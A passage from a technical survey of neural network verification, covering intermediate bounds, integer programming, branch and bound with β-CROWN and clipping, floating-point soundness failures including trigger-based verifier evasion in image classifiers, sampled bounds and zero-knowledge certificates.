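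| Source of intermediate bounds | Unstable neurons | Interval width | Problems solved | Seconds for tightening | Seconds in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 4 | 712 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 62 | 4 | 349 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 61 | 5 | 346 |
| Integer programs, all layers | 102 | 12.9 | 79 | 121 | 202 |
| Integer programs, rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | 80 | 90 | 155 |

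The integer programs left far fewer unstable neurons than α-CROWN, so the final program needed far fewer integer variables. On average, this saved more time than the extra tightening took. When little time was available, however, the fast methods solved more problems.

α-CROWN nearly halved the average interval width compared with CROWN but solved one problem fewer. It stabilised only about 32 more neurons, which may explain why the narrower intervals didn't help more.

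If every program ran to completion, including all layers would always give intervals at least as tight as a rolling horizon. With a 30-second limit, the rolling horizon's intervals were slightly narrower on average, because smaller programs make more progress in that time. Including all layers still gave tighter final linear relaxations, with an average lower bound of −0.64, compared with −24.8 for the rolling horizon and −578 for α-CROWN.

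The running times are not directly comparable, because the integer programs used 512 CPU threads and α-CROWN used one GPU. The integer programs took 90 seconds for tightening, which corresponds to as much as 13 hours on a single thread. α-CROWN needed 5 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues studied the choice of horizon on only one problem, which no complete verifier in the competition had solved. A horizon of 2 stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a horizon of 3 stabilised almost as many as when every layer was included. Without the 30-second limit, tightening some of the later layers took more than four hours but stabilised few more neurons. With the limit, their method solved the whole problem within five minutes.

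### Cheaper integer programs

Using fewer integer variables also reduces the computation. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) show in *SART* that a neuron in the layer just before the target often doesn't need one. To find an upper limit on p2 = a1 − a2, the solver makes a2 as small as the constraints a2 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ h2 allow, which is ReLU(h2). So a2 needs no integer variable, but a1 does. For the lower limit, a2 needs one and a1 doesn't.

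Computing the upper bound of p1 = a1 + a2 − 1 requires both integer variables, while computing the lower bound requires neither. Over the two computations, this halves the number of integer variables from the last layer. The hardest program is smallest when positive and negative weights are balanced. They are balanced for p2, so each of its bounds has two cases, whereas the upper bound of p1 has four.

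Xu, Zhang and Du also prove that, unless P = NP, the variables for earlier layers can't be reduced in this way. Their verifier, LayerABS, therefore works forward through the network and treats each hidden layer in turn as the last one. The resulting tight bounds stabilise neurons in later layers, so those neurons need no integer variables.

Across the benchmarks, the new encoding alone reduced running time by up to 34.4% compared with standard integer programming. LayerABS, which also uses abstraction techniques, reduced it by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN, a version of α-CROWN for branch and bound.

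### Combining relaxations of different strength

Joint bounds on several neurons also get past the limit of 2 on p1, but computing them for all neurons is slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes using the ordinary relaxation for most neurons and computing joint bounds only for a small subset chosen by a heuristic.

Khalife and colleagues use semidefinite programs to enclose each hidden layer's outputs in a polytope, a region with flat faces. Linear programs over this polytope then bound the next layer's pre-activations. On the aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the method made the sixth layer's intervals 61.9% narrower on average than IBP's. Adding faces that relate pairs of neurons increased the reduction to about 96% to 98%.

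Khalife and colleagues also ran α-CROWN with their intermediate bounds, which made its output intervals about 33% narrower. α-CROWN's interval for the first output had an average width of 373, so a reduction of this size would bring it to about 250, compared with 93 for their semidefinite method. Better intermediate bounds therefore appear to close less than half of the gap between the two methods, and the rest probably comes from relaxing each neuron separately in the final pass.

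The semidefinite solver took 0.03 seconds per face in the first layer and 14.2 seconds per face in the sixth, and each neuron needs at least two faces. An ordinary α-CROWN run took 3.1 seconds for a whole network. Different processors can compute a layer's faces in parallel.

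## Intermediate bounds when the problem is split into cases

The methods described so far compute one set of intermediate bounds for the whole input region. If the output bound is too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each one separately, and splits again any case whose bound is still too loose. The claim holds once every remaining case is proved, and the worst bound among the cases is a sound bound for the whole region. Each split can also narrow the ranges of many hidden neurons, but a verifier benefits from this only if it updates its intermediate bounds.

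### Splitting the input box

One option is to halve the interval of an input coordinate. In α,β-CROWN, as Li and colleagues describe it, the verifier keeps a stack of unproved boxes and bounds a large batch of them in parallel on a GPU. It splits each box that it fails to prove and returns both halves to the stack. On a smaller box, the pre-activations have narrower ranges, so the lines fit better and more ReLUs become stable.

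The simplest rule splits the box's longest side. The rule they usually prefer multiplies each side's length by the size of that coordinate's coefficient in the output's linear bound, and splits the coordinate with the largest product. In the example network, that bound is 0.667·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2.333 and both sides have length 2, so the rule picks x1. The table shows the upper bounds on y if the verifier recomputes everything on each half:

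| Split | Half below 0 | Half above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 at 0 | 1.25 | 3.33 |
| x2 at 0 | 2.01 | 3.25 |

Both splits improve on 3.5, but splitting x2 gives the smaller worst case, so the rule picks the wrong coordinate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't always help.

Input splitting suits problems with few inputs, such as most control problems, because halving each of n coordinates once produces 2^n boxes. For an image with hundreds of pixels, that is far too many to verify.

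### Splitting on a neuron

For image networks, verifiers usually split on the sign of an unstable pre-activation z. One case assumes z ≥ 0, the other assumes z ≤ 0, and the ReLU is linear in both. N unstable neurons give up to 2^N cases, and this maximum halves each time tighter intermediate bounds make one of those neurons stable.

A split also affects neurons that the verifier didn't split. In the example network, suppose h2 ≤ 0. Then a2 = 0, p1 = a1 − 1 and p2 = a1. If the verifier keeps the old intervals, [−1, 2] for p1 and [−2, 2] for p2, it gets

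y ≤ 0.667·p1 + 0.5·p2 + 1.667 = 1.167·a1 + 1 ≤ 0.583·h1 + 2.167

which is at most 3.33. New backward passes give [−1, 1] for p1 and [0, 2] for p2, so the ReLU at p2 is now stable. The final pass becomes

y ≤ 0.5·p1 + 0.5 + p2 = 1.5·a1 ≤ 0.75·h1 + 1.5

which is at most 3, the true maximum. The next table adds the other case and splits it again on h1. "Recomputed" means that the verifier keeps the tighter of the old and new limits for each neuron:

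| Case | Bound on y, old intervals | Bound on y, recomputed | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 ≤ 0 | 3.33 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 ≥ 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3 |
| h2 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ 0 | 3.33 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 ≥ 0 and h1 ≤ 0 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

Three cases are enough to prove y ≤ 3 if the verifier recomputes the intervals. If it keeps the old ones, the bound stays at 3.33 even when both first-layer ReLUs are linear, because the upper line for ReLU(p1) still has to cover values up to 2. The verifier would then need to split on p1 as well.

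The order of the splits also matters. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the output bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) runs actual bounding passes on BaBSR's best few candidates. In tests by Wang and colleagues on a small CIFAR-10 network, switching from BaBSR to FSB cut the average time per problem from 226 to 118 seconds.

### Multipliers for the split constraints

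A backward pass that only replaces the split ReLU by the correct line ignores the condition that defines the case. If h2 ≥ 0, then a2 = h2, and the pass for p2 gives

p2 ≤ (h1/2 + 1) − h2 = −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1

On the box, this line has a maximum of 3, at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. But h2 is −2 there, so the point doesn't belong to the case. The new upper bound of 3 is worse than the old one, which was 2.

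Wang and colleagues solve this problem in β-CROWN with a Lagrange multiplier β for each split neuron. Since h2 is never negative in this case, adding β·h2 to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0:

p2 ≤ (β − 0.5)·x1 + (1.5 − β)·x2 + 1

At β = 0.5 the right side is x2 + 1, which is at most 2, the exact limit. For a lower bound, the verifier subtracts β·h2 instead of adding it. If the case assumes h2 ≤ 0, the verifier subtracts β·h2 for an upper bound and adds it for a lower bound.

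In the backward pass, this only means adding β to the coefficient of h2 before substituting the linear layer below it, so the pass takes about as long as before. The verifier improves the multipliers and the α-CROWN slopes together by gradient steps.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same final bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxation and the split constraints. Multipliers in the final pass therefore can't compensate for loose intermediate bounds. In the case h2 ≤ 0 with the old intermediate bounds, the final bound of 3.33 is reached at x1 = x2 = 1, which satisfies h2 ≤ 0, so no multiplier can lower it.

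Multipliers can also be used to detect contradictory cases. If h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 0, then p1 = −1, so no input satisfies a further case with p1 ≥ 0. Adding β·p1 to an upper bound in that case subtracts β, so the bound falls without limit as β grows. The earlier verifier in *Fast and Complete* had no multipliers and needed a linear-programming solver to rule out such cases.

On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN with BaBSR needed an average of 205 cases and 6 seconds per problem, compared with 2,455 cases and 106 seconds for *Fast and Complete*. The times come from different experiments, so the number of cases, which depends less on the hardware, is a fairer comparison. On the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN with branch and bound verified 70.5% of the images, far more than the best linear program or SDP-FO, and took 21 seconds per image.

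### Why verifiers keep the old intermediate bounds

β-CROWN can also use multipliers in the passes for hidden neurons, each with its own slopes and multipliers. Wang and colleagues implemented this but found it too costly to repeat in every case. They compute the intermediate bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards update only the intervals of the neurons they split.

The recursion that computes the intervals takes much more arithmetic than the final pass. In a large network, a verifier that keeps the old intervals can therefore bound thousands of cases with the computation needed to recompute the intervals once. Keeping them worked better on most of the networks tested. But every case then inherits the looseness of the initial intervals, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

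### Turning cases into constraints on the input

*Clip-and-Verify* tightens the intermediate bounds in each case without new backward passes. The initial run bounds each pre-activation above and below by linear functions of the input, which the verifier stores and reuses. These bounds remain valid in every case because each case covers only part of the original region.

If a case assumes z ≥ 0, the stored upper line for z must also be non-negative, because it is at least as large as z. If the case assumes z ≤ 0, the stored lower line must be at most 0. Both are linear constraints on the input. For a first-layer neuron the constraint is exact, so h2 ≥ 0 is the same as x2 ≤ x1. For a deeper neuron it may keep some inputs that don't belong to the case, but it never removes one that does.

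An output bound that fails to prove the claim still provides a constraint. Suppose the claim is y < 3.2. The first run gave y ≤ 0.667·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2.333, which proves the claim wherever the right side is below 3.2. Only inputs with

0.667·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 0.867

still need a proof.

### Complete clipping

The more precise method, complete clipping, takes a neuron's stored upper line a·x + c and finds its maximum over the part of the box where g·x + h ≤ 0. This is a linear program with one variable per input coordinate, but its dual has only one variable:

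upper limit = min over β ≥ 0 of max over x in the box of a·x + c − β(g·x + h)

For a given β, the inner maximum follows directly from the signs of the coefficients a_j − βg_j. As a function of β, this maximum is convex and piecewise linear, with a bend wherever a coefficient changes sign, so its minimum is at a bend or at β = 0. The verifier finds it by sorting the values a_j/g_j and updating the slope at each bend until it is no longer negative. This takes O(n log n) steps for n inputs, and the result is exact for a single constraint.

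Suppose the initial run on the example network had used slope 1 instead of 0 for the lower line of ReLU(h2). The stored upper line for p2 would then be −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1. In the case h2 ≥ 0, the constraint is x2 − x1 ≤ 0. The bound is 3 at β = 0, falls with slope −2 until it reaches 2 at β = 0.5, stays at 2 until β = 1.5 and then rises. Complete clipping therefore returns 2, the same value obtained with β-CROWN's multiplier.

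With several constraints, the verifier optimises one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed. The result is always sound but may not be optimal. On one aircraft collision avoidance problem, one round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. The solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was about equally accurate.

Clipping every neuron in every case can take too long, so the verifier can clip only the neurons with the highest scores in each layer. A neuron's score is its ReLU's gap at zero, −lu/(u − l), multiplied by a measure of how much that gap affects the output bound.

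### Relaxed clipping

Relaxed clipping, the method that needs less computation, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying the constraint. It then re-evaluates all the stored lines on the new box, rather than treating hidden neurons one by one.

To find the new limit for one coordinate, the verifier sets all the other coordinates to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy. *Clip-and-Verify* works through a network with x1 in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1]:

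- z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6
- z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7
- f = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

The claim is f ≥ 0, and the case to prove is z1 ≤ 0. The constraint x1 − 7·x2 + 6 ≤ 0 is easiest to satisfy for x1 when x2 = 1, which gives x1 ≤ 1. It is easiest for x2 when x1 = −1, which gives x2 ≥ 5/7. The table compares the two methods:

| Method | Input box | Upper limit on z1 | Upper limit on z2 | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
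| Before the split | [−1, 2] × [−2, 1] | 22 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Relaxed clipping | [−1, 1] × [0.71, 1] | 2 | −2.71 | −2 |
| Complete clipping | [−1, 2] × [−2, 1] | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Both methods show that z2 is always negative when z1 is, so splitting one neuron also stabilises the other. Relaxed clipping fails to finish the proof only because the example doesn't use the fact that the split makes ReLU(z1) zero. A verifier that used this fact would get f = 0 with either method.

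A constraint can also have no effect under relaxed clipping. In the case h2 ≥ 0 of the example network, the constraint x2 ≤ x1 removes half of the square, but the remaining triangle still touches all four sides, so the box doesn't shrink. The line −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1 therefore keeps its maximum of 3, whereas complete clipping lowered it to 2.

*Clip-and-Verify* notes that relaxed clipping can become less effective when the input has many dimensions. For example, if 100 coordinates lie in [−1, 1] and their sum must be at most −50, the constraint removes almost all of the box's volume, but each coordinate can still take any value in its interval, so clipping cannot shrink the box.

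With several constraints, the order can matter. Given x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ x1, applying both in parallel to the original square lowers only the upper bound on x1. If the verifier applies x1 ≤ 0 first and then uses the smaller box for x2 ≤ x1, it also gets x2 ≤ 0. The standard version applies all constraints in parallel because this suits GPUs better.

Re-evaluating the stored lines improves on the old intervals but doesn't match a full new run, because the lines themselves were built for the larger box. For the half of the example network's box with x1 ≤ 0, the upper limits are:

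| Intermediate bounds | p1 | p2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from the whole box | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Stored lines re-evaluated | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Recomputed by new backward passes | 0.33 | 1 | 1.25 |
| True maximum | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 were unstable, re-evaluating the lines took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the bounds.

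### Using the claim to tighten hidden layers

Constraints from the output can complete a proof without a split. For the claim y < 3.2, relaxed clipping with the constraint 0.667·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 0.867 shrinks the box to x1 in [0.55, 1] and x2 in [0.4, 1], about 7% of its original area. On this smaller box, h1 and p2 are always positive, so two of the four ReLUs are stable. Recomputing the bounds there gives y ≤ 3.01, which proves the claim.

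In branch and bound over inputs, *Clip-and-Verify* splits each unproved box before clipping it. Both halves inherit the parent's constraint, and because each half is smaller, the constraint can often remove more of it.

INVPROP is another method that uses output constraints to tighten the bounds on hidden layers. The example network shows why this can work. To prove y < 3.2, assume the opposite, y ≥ 3.2. The upper lines for the last two ReLUs give

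0.667·p1 + 0.5·p2 + 1.667 ≥ 3.2

Since p2 is at most 2, p1 must be at least 0.8. Since p1 is at most 2, p2 must be at least 0.4. Both ReLUs are therefore linear on every possible counterexample, and y = p1 + p2 = 2·a1 − 1. The upper line for a1 gives y ≤ h1 + 1 ≤ 3, which contradicts the assumption.

These narrower intervals hold only for inputs that violate the claim. They are valid in a proof by contradiction, but the verifier can't reuse them as general bounds on the network or in the proof of a different claim.

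### How much clipping helps

*Clip-and-Verify* tested both methods inside α,β-CROWN. On three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box, the results were:

| Benchmark | Method | Cases | Seconds | Problems verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 | 40 |
| lsnc | Relaxed, after the split | 66.4 million | 98 | 40 |
| lsnc | Complete | 5.3 million | 84 | 40 |
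| acasxu (aircraft collision avoidance) | No clipping | 7.2 million | 281 | 138 |
| acasxu | Relaxed, after the split | 2.6 million | 150 | 139 |
| acasxu | Complete | 1.5 million | 169 | 139 |
| nn4sys (networks in computer systems) | No clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 | 194 |
| nn4sys | Relaxed, after the split | 2.3 million | 1,166 | 194 |
| nn4sys | Complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 | 194 |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but each case took longer. On lsnc, it reduced the number of cases by 96% but the time by only 27%, because the average case took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it removed 52% of the cases but nearly doubled the total time. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on every benchmark. Across the three benchmarks, clipping verified only one additional problem.

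The benefit was clearer on harder control problems. For a model of a drone moving in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to prove stability within three days. The proof took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the proof had to cover a larger region, only complete clipping succeeded, in 29 hours.

For image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons, the comparison is with β-CROWN. The table gives the share of images verified and the average number of cases per verified image:

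| Network | Verified, β-CROWN | Verified, with clipping | Cases, β-CROWN | Cases, with clipping | Upper limit on the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 74.0% | 2,713 | 2,396 | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 45.5% | 12,621 | 1,037 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 49.0% | 7,256 | 4,951 | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 63.0% | 1,536 | 153 | 84.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5% | 70.0% | 831 | 188 | 78.5% |

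Clipping raised the share of verified images by only 0 to 3.5 percentage points, although it sometimes cut the number of cases by a factor of ten or more. This would be expected if the number of cases grows exponentially with a problem's difficulty, because a tenfold saving would then bring only slightly harder problems within reach. Clipping also combines with other improvements. BICCOS, a verifier that derives extra constraints during branch and bound, verified 60.5% of the CIFAR-100 images without clipping and 65.5% with it.

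Clipping more neurons can reduce the number of cases but take longer overall. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Mix, clipping 20 neurons per layer left 4,462 cases per image and took 4.2 seconds, while clipping every unstable neuron left 1,882 cases and took 8.2 seconds. On lsnc, where the networks are small, clipping every unstable neuron was fastest. Memory also limits the method, because memory use grows with the product of the number of cases in a batch, the number of neurons in the largest layer and the number of constraints.

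α,β-CROWN, which now includes these methods, won the 2025 edition of the verification competition VNN-COMP, as it had in 2021. A competition score measures the whole tool, so the benchmark comparisons above are better evidence for the effect of clipping.

### Splitting other nonlinearities

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, can split an input z at any point s, with one case for z ≤ s and one for z ≥ s. Each case has a narrower interval, so the bounding lines or planes fit the function more closely. The method allows any split point because zero is not always a useful place to split for tanh, GELU or a product.

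Splitting the input range of a neuron with a curved activation function never makes the function linear, so the verifier can split the same neuron repeatedly. The argument that a ReLU network needs at most 2^N cases therefore doesn't apply. Tighter intermediate bounds still help after such a neuron is split, whereas a ReLU needs none once the sign of its input is known.

Clipping also works with these splits, since the stored upper line turns z ≥ s into a linear constraint on the input. *Clip-and-Verify* tested this on a vision Transformer with about 76,000 parameters. Clipping reduced the average number of cases per verified image from 150 to 85 and the time from 22 to 11 seconds, but the share of images verified rose only from 59% to 61%.

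## Rounding, sampled intermediate bounds and checkable certificates

An output bound is sound only if every intermediate bound it depends on is sound. If an intermediate interval is too narrow, the lines built on it are invalid and the output bound may be false. An interval that is too wide only makes the output bound looser.

In the example network, p1 ranges over [−1, 1]. Suppose a faulty program returns [−1, 0]. The verifier then treats the ReLU at p1 as inactive and sets both of its lines to 0. With slope 0 for the lower line of a2, the final pass gives

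y ≤ 0.5·p2 + 1 = 0.5·a1 − 0.5·a2 + 1 ≤ 0.25·h1 + 1.5

so the verifier concludes that y ≤ 2, although y reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. If the next layer contains a neuron with pre-activation y − 2.5, the verifier declares that neuron inactive too, although its pre-activation can reach 0.5. Every later step is correct given its inputs, so nothing in the rest of the computation exposes the mistake.

If the upper limit u is too low by δ, the upper line falls below the ReLU by at most −lδ/(u − l), which is less than δ. This shortfall matters when the claim holds by an equally small margin, or when later weights magnify it.

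### Rounding errors

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1.

Outward rounding prevents rounding errors from making an interval too narrow. The program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact value stays between them. Jia and Rinard (2020) report in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that DeepZ and DeepPoly both do this. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) add in *No Soundness in the Real World* that DeepPoly evaluates its linear expressions with interval arithmetic, while DeepZ widens its intervals to cover rounding.

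The two papers differ on whether verifiers in the CROWN family give correct bounds despite rounding. Szász and colleagues count them among the verifiers that correctly bound the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard say this only of DeepZ and DeepPoly, and warn that most other fast methods ignore rounding.

### False claims that verifiers accepted

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses integer programming. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then used the solver to find the image in the verified region around it that came closest to being misclassified. They made random changes on the order of 10⁻⁷ to that image's pixels, staying inside the region, until rounding error changed the network's classification.

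They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five implementations of the convolutional layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The largest score margin that the search overcame was 0.00032. One fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. To make it give a wrong answer, Jia and Rinard built a network whose last hidden neuron has a maximum pre-activation of exactly 0 over the region, and CROWN proved that this neuron is never active. The network compares the neuron's output with 10⁻⁷. In all five implementations, rounding pushed the output above that threshold for some inputs, which changed the label. Multiplying the scores by 10⁷ makes the difference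 between them ordinary in size.

Natural images can also be affected. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports misclassified inputs within the certified radius of unaltered test images and proposes interval arithmetic as a remedy.

### When the deployed network differs from the ideal one

Outward rounding guarantees a bound on the network evaluated in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its own computations. Szász and colleagues prove that a bound that holds in exact arithmetic can fail for the deployed network, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order in which its terms are added.

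Their hardest test uses a neuron that adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω, where ω is 2⁵³ in double precision. The exact sum is 512. At this size, ω + 1 rounds back to ω, so the order matters:

| Order | Deployed result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Ones, ω, −ω | 512 | [512, 512] |
| ω, ones, −ω | 0 | [0, 1024] |

Outward rounding guarantees that both intervals contain the exact sum. But if the verifier adds in the first order and the deployed network adds in the second, the verifier's interval does not contain the network's result.

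Szász and colleagues used such neurons as triggers for hidden behaviour in an MNIST classifier. One network had an accuracy of 98.11% in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. All ten verifier configurations they tested, including DeepPoly, DeepZ and β-CROWN on CPU and GPU, missed both a trigger based on precision and the 512-ones trigger, although the 512-ones trigger did not activate in any of the eight software and hardware setups they tried. An easier trigger based on order activated in one setup. DeepPoly and DeepZ detected it, possibly because their intervals are wider, but β-CROWN missed it.

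These attacks require a maliciously designed network. Szász and colleagues show that, for a deployment that always adds in one known order, interval arithmetic with the same order and precision is sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find an order that gives an extreme result, a problem they suspect is NP-hard. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary guarantees nothing, and suggest restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid so that rounding differences disappear.

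### Intermediate bounds from random samples

Marzari and colleagues deliberately use intervals that may be too narrow, in exchange for a probabilistic guarantee. Their method, PT-LiRPA, replaces the recursion for hidden neurons with sampling:

1. Draw n inputs uniformly and independently from the region.
2. Run the network on each and record every hidden pre-activation.
3. Use the smallest and largest recorded values as l and u, with or without a correction.
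4. Build the lines from these intervals and run an ordinary backward pass.

Without the correction, the guarantee covers only part of the region. For a confidence level ψ and a fraction R, Marzari and colleagues state that

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R

samples are enough for one neuron's interval to hold on at least a fraction R of inputs with probability ψ. This is the standard count for a single limit, and an interval with two sampled ends needs more. For ψ = R = 0.95 the formula gives 59 samples, but with 59 samples the confidence for both ends together is only about 80%.

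For a network with m neurons, the method draws a separate sample for each neuron and uses a stricter version of the formula. The resulting theorem is that, with probability at least ψ, the linear bound on the output holds for at least a fraction R of inputs drawn uniformly from the region. The theorem does not limit how far the output can violate the bound on the remaining inputs.

The correction is meant to extend the guarantee to every input. Let Y1 and Y2 be the smallest and second-smallest sampled values. The corrected lower limit is

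Y1 − (Y2 − Y1)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)

where the method estimates a from how the low sampled values are spread. The upper limit is similar. Marzari and colleagues state that one neuron's corrected interval contains its whole range with probability at least 1 − 2p, so the output bound holds on the entire region with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

This relies on extreme value theory, which describes the smallest values in very large samples. It assumes that the sampled minimum follows a particular limiting distribution. Marzari and colleagues justify this assumption for smooth networks. For ReLU networks, they propose splitting every ReLU into its linear cases and discarding samples that fall outside the case being considered.

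On their small network f, whose exact range is about [−33, 18.9], CROWN gives [−42, 24.3]. With 10,000 samples and the correction, the backward pass gives [−34.9, 24.3]. Applying the corrected sampling directly to the output gives an upper limit of 18.83, which is invalid because the true maximum is 18.89. The backward pass still gives a valid bound because its looseness is larger than the sampling error.

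### Gains and doubts

Marzari and colleagues used 350,000 samples and a stated confidence of at least 99%. On ten images per network, the average certified radius was 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's. Randomized smoothing, a probabilistic method that adds noise to the input, did better on one of the seven networks. They also put sampled intervals into α,β-CROWN and ran it on competition problems:

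| Benchmark | Problems | Proved, sound intervals | Proved, sampled intervals | Seconds, sound | Seconds, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 45 | 42 | 42 | 26 | 16 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 15 | 15 | 90 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10 with bias fields | 72 | 69 | 71 | 1,554 | 409 |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 15 | 21 | 1,430 | 426 |

The eight additional proofs are for problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided, so there is no exact answer to compare them with.

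Random samples can miss rare inputs that an attacker could deliberately search for. Marzari and colleagues reply that worst-case verification is too conservative when violations are rare, because a single bad input makes a whole region fail. They present the method as a complement for problems on which provable verifiers fail, and rely on the correction to cover the inputs that sampling missed.

That reply is weak for images, because random sampling almost never comes near the extremes of a function with many inputs. For example, if a neuron adds 784 inputs, each in [−1, 1], its pre-activation ranges over [−784, 784]. The standard deviation of a random sum is only about 16, so the largest of 350,000 samples will typically be around 75. The sampled interval is then less than a tenth as wide as the true one.

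The results also suggest that the sampled intervals were too narrow. Marzari and colleagues report a gain of about 60% in the radius on two-layer MNIST networks from the original CROWN experiments. These networks have only one hidden layer, judging by the parameter counts that Zhong and colleagues give for the same series. CROWN's intervals for a first hidden layer are exact, so sampled intervals can improve the radius only by leaving out values that some inputs reach.

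The correction grows quickly as the required confidence rises. With a = 3, it is about 33 times the gap between the two smallest samples at p = 0.01. A network with 1,000 neurons needs p = 0.000005 for 1 − 2mp to reach 0.99, and the correction is then about 67,000 times the gap. Marzari and colleagues report an average correction of 8% to 10% of the smallest sampled value, but they measured it at p = 0.01.

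An invalid intermediate interval does not always produce a false output bound. In a comparison with exact intervals on one image, all ten output intervals contained the true range. This is encouraging, but one image is far too small a test to support a 99% guarantee against an attacker who chooses the input.

### Checking a CROWN computation without seeing the weights

A checker can verify a CROWN result without relying on the program that produced it. Given the weights, the lines and the intervals, it confirms that each line is valid on its interval, each matrix step is correct, and each interval follows from concretisation. Checking a line is easier than finding it because the checker doesn't have to search for a tangent point.

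Checking a certificate normally requires access to the weights, which may be a trade secret. Zhong and colleagues avoid this requirement with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their system, PANDA, first runs CROWN on numbers rounded to integers. The model owner then publishes commitments, which fix the weights and all intermediate results without revealing them, and proves that the committed values satisfy every equation in the computation. These equations cover the backward passes for each hidden layer, the resulting intervals, and the final comparison with the claimed bound.

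For an unstable ReLU, the owner proves that the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval. The lower line must have intercept 0 and a slope α that satisfies α(α − 1) = 0, so α is 0 or 1.

For S-shaped functions such as tanh, it is enough, as before, to compare an upper line h with the activation σ at four points: l, u, and the points z1 ≤ 0 ≤ z2 where σ has the same slope as h. A direct check would skip z2 if it lies outside the interval, but revealing whether it does would leak information about l and u, and so about the weights. PANDA instead requires h ≥ σ at l, u and z1, together with

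(u − z2)(h(z2) − σ(z2)) ≥ 0

The product forces the line to be at least as high as the curve at z2 if z2 is below u, but the line may be lower there if z2 is above u. On [−1.5, 0.2], for example, the chord of tanh is a valid upper line with slope 0.65, and z2 is 0.68. The chord is 0.08 below the curve at z2, but both factors are negative, so the check succeeds. Zhong and colleagues prove that every line passing the check is valid and that CROWN's own lines always pass.

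They timed the system on one processor core. The layer counts include the output layer:

| MNIST network | Proving | Checking | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons per hidden layer, ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons, ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

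The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters. The benefit is secrecy rather than speed, because checking a proof takes more than 20 times as long as running CROWN. An earlier system, FairProof, lists the possible activation patterns, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. FairProof failed on all five problems tested with the smallest network in the table, running out of time on four and memory on one.

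The tested code does not yet hide the weights, because it uses simpler variants of the cryptographic protocols. Zhong and colleagues expect the full versions to increase proving time by a small constant factor. The design also reveals the network's architecture.

Rounding is a more serious gap. When PANDA rescales a number, it rounds down and proves that it did so correctly, but rounding an upper bound down can make it too low. A valid proof therefore shows that the rounded computation was done correctly, but doesn't guarantee that the original network is robust. In tests, PANDA accepted every claim that CROWN had proved, and on the MNIST networks its output bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.33% on average. Zhong and colleagues point to Azkaban, a zero-knowledge system based on DeepZ, which uses interval analysis to stay sound under such rounding, though PANDA is faster and produces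 smaller proofs.

### Machine-checked bounds

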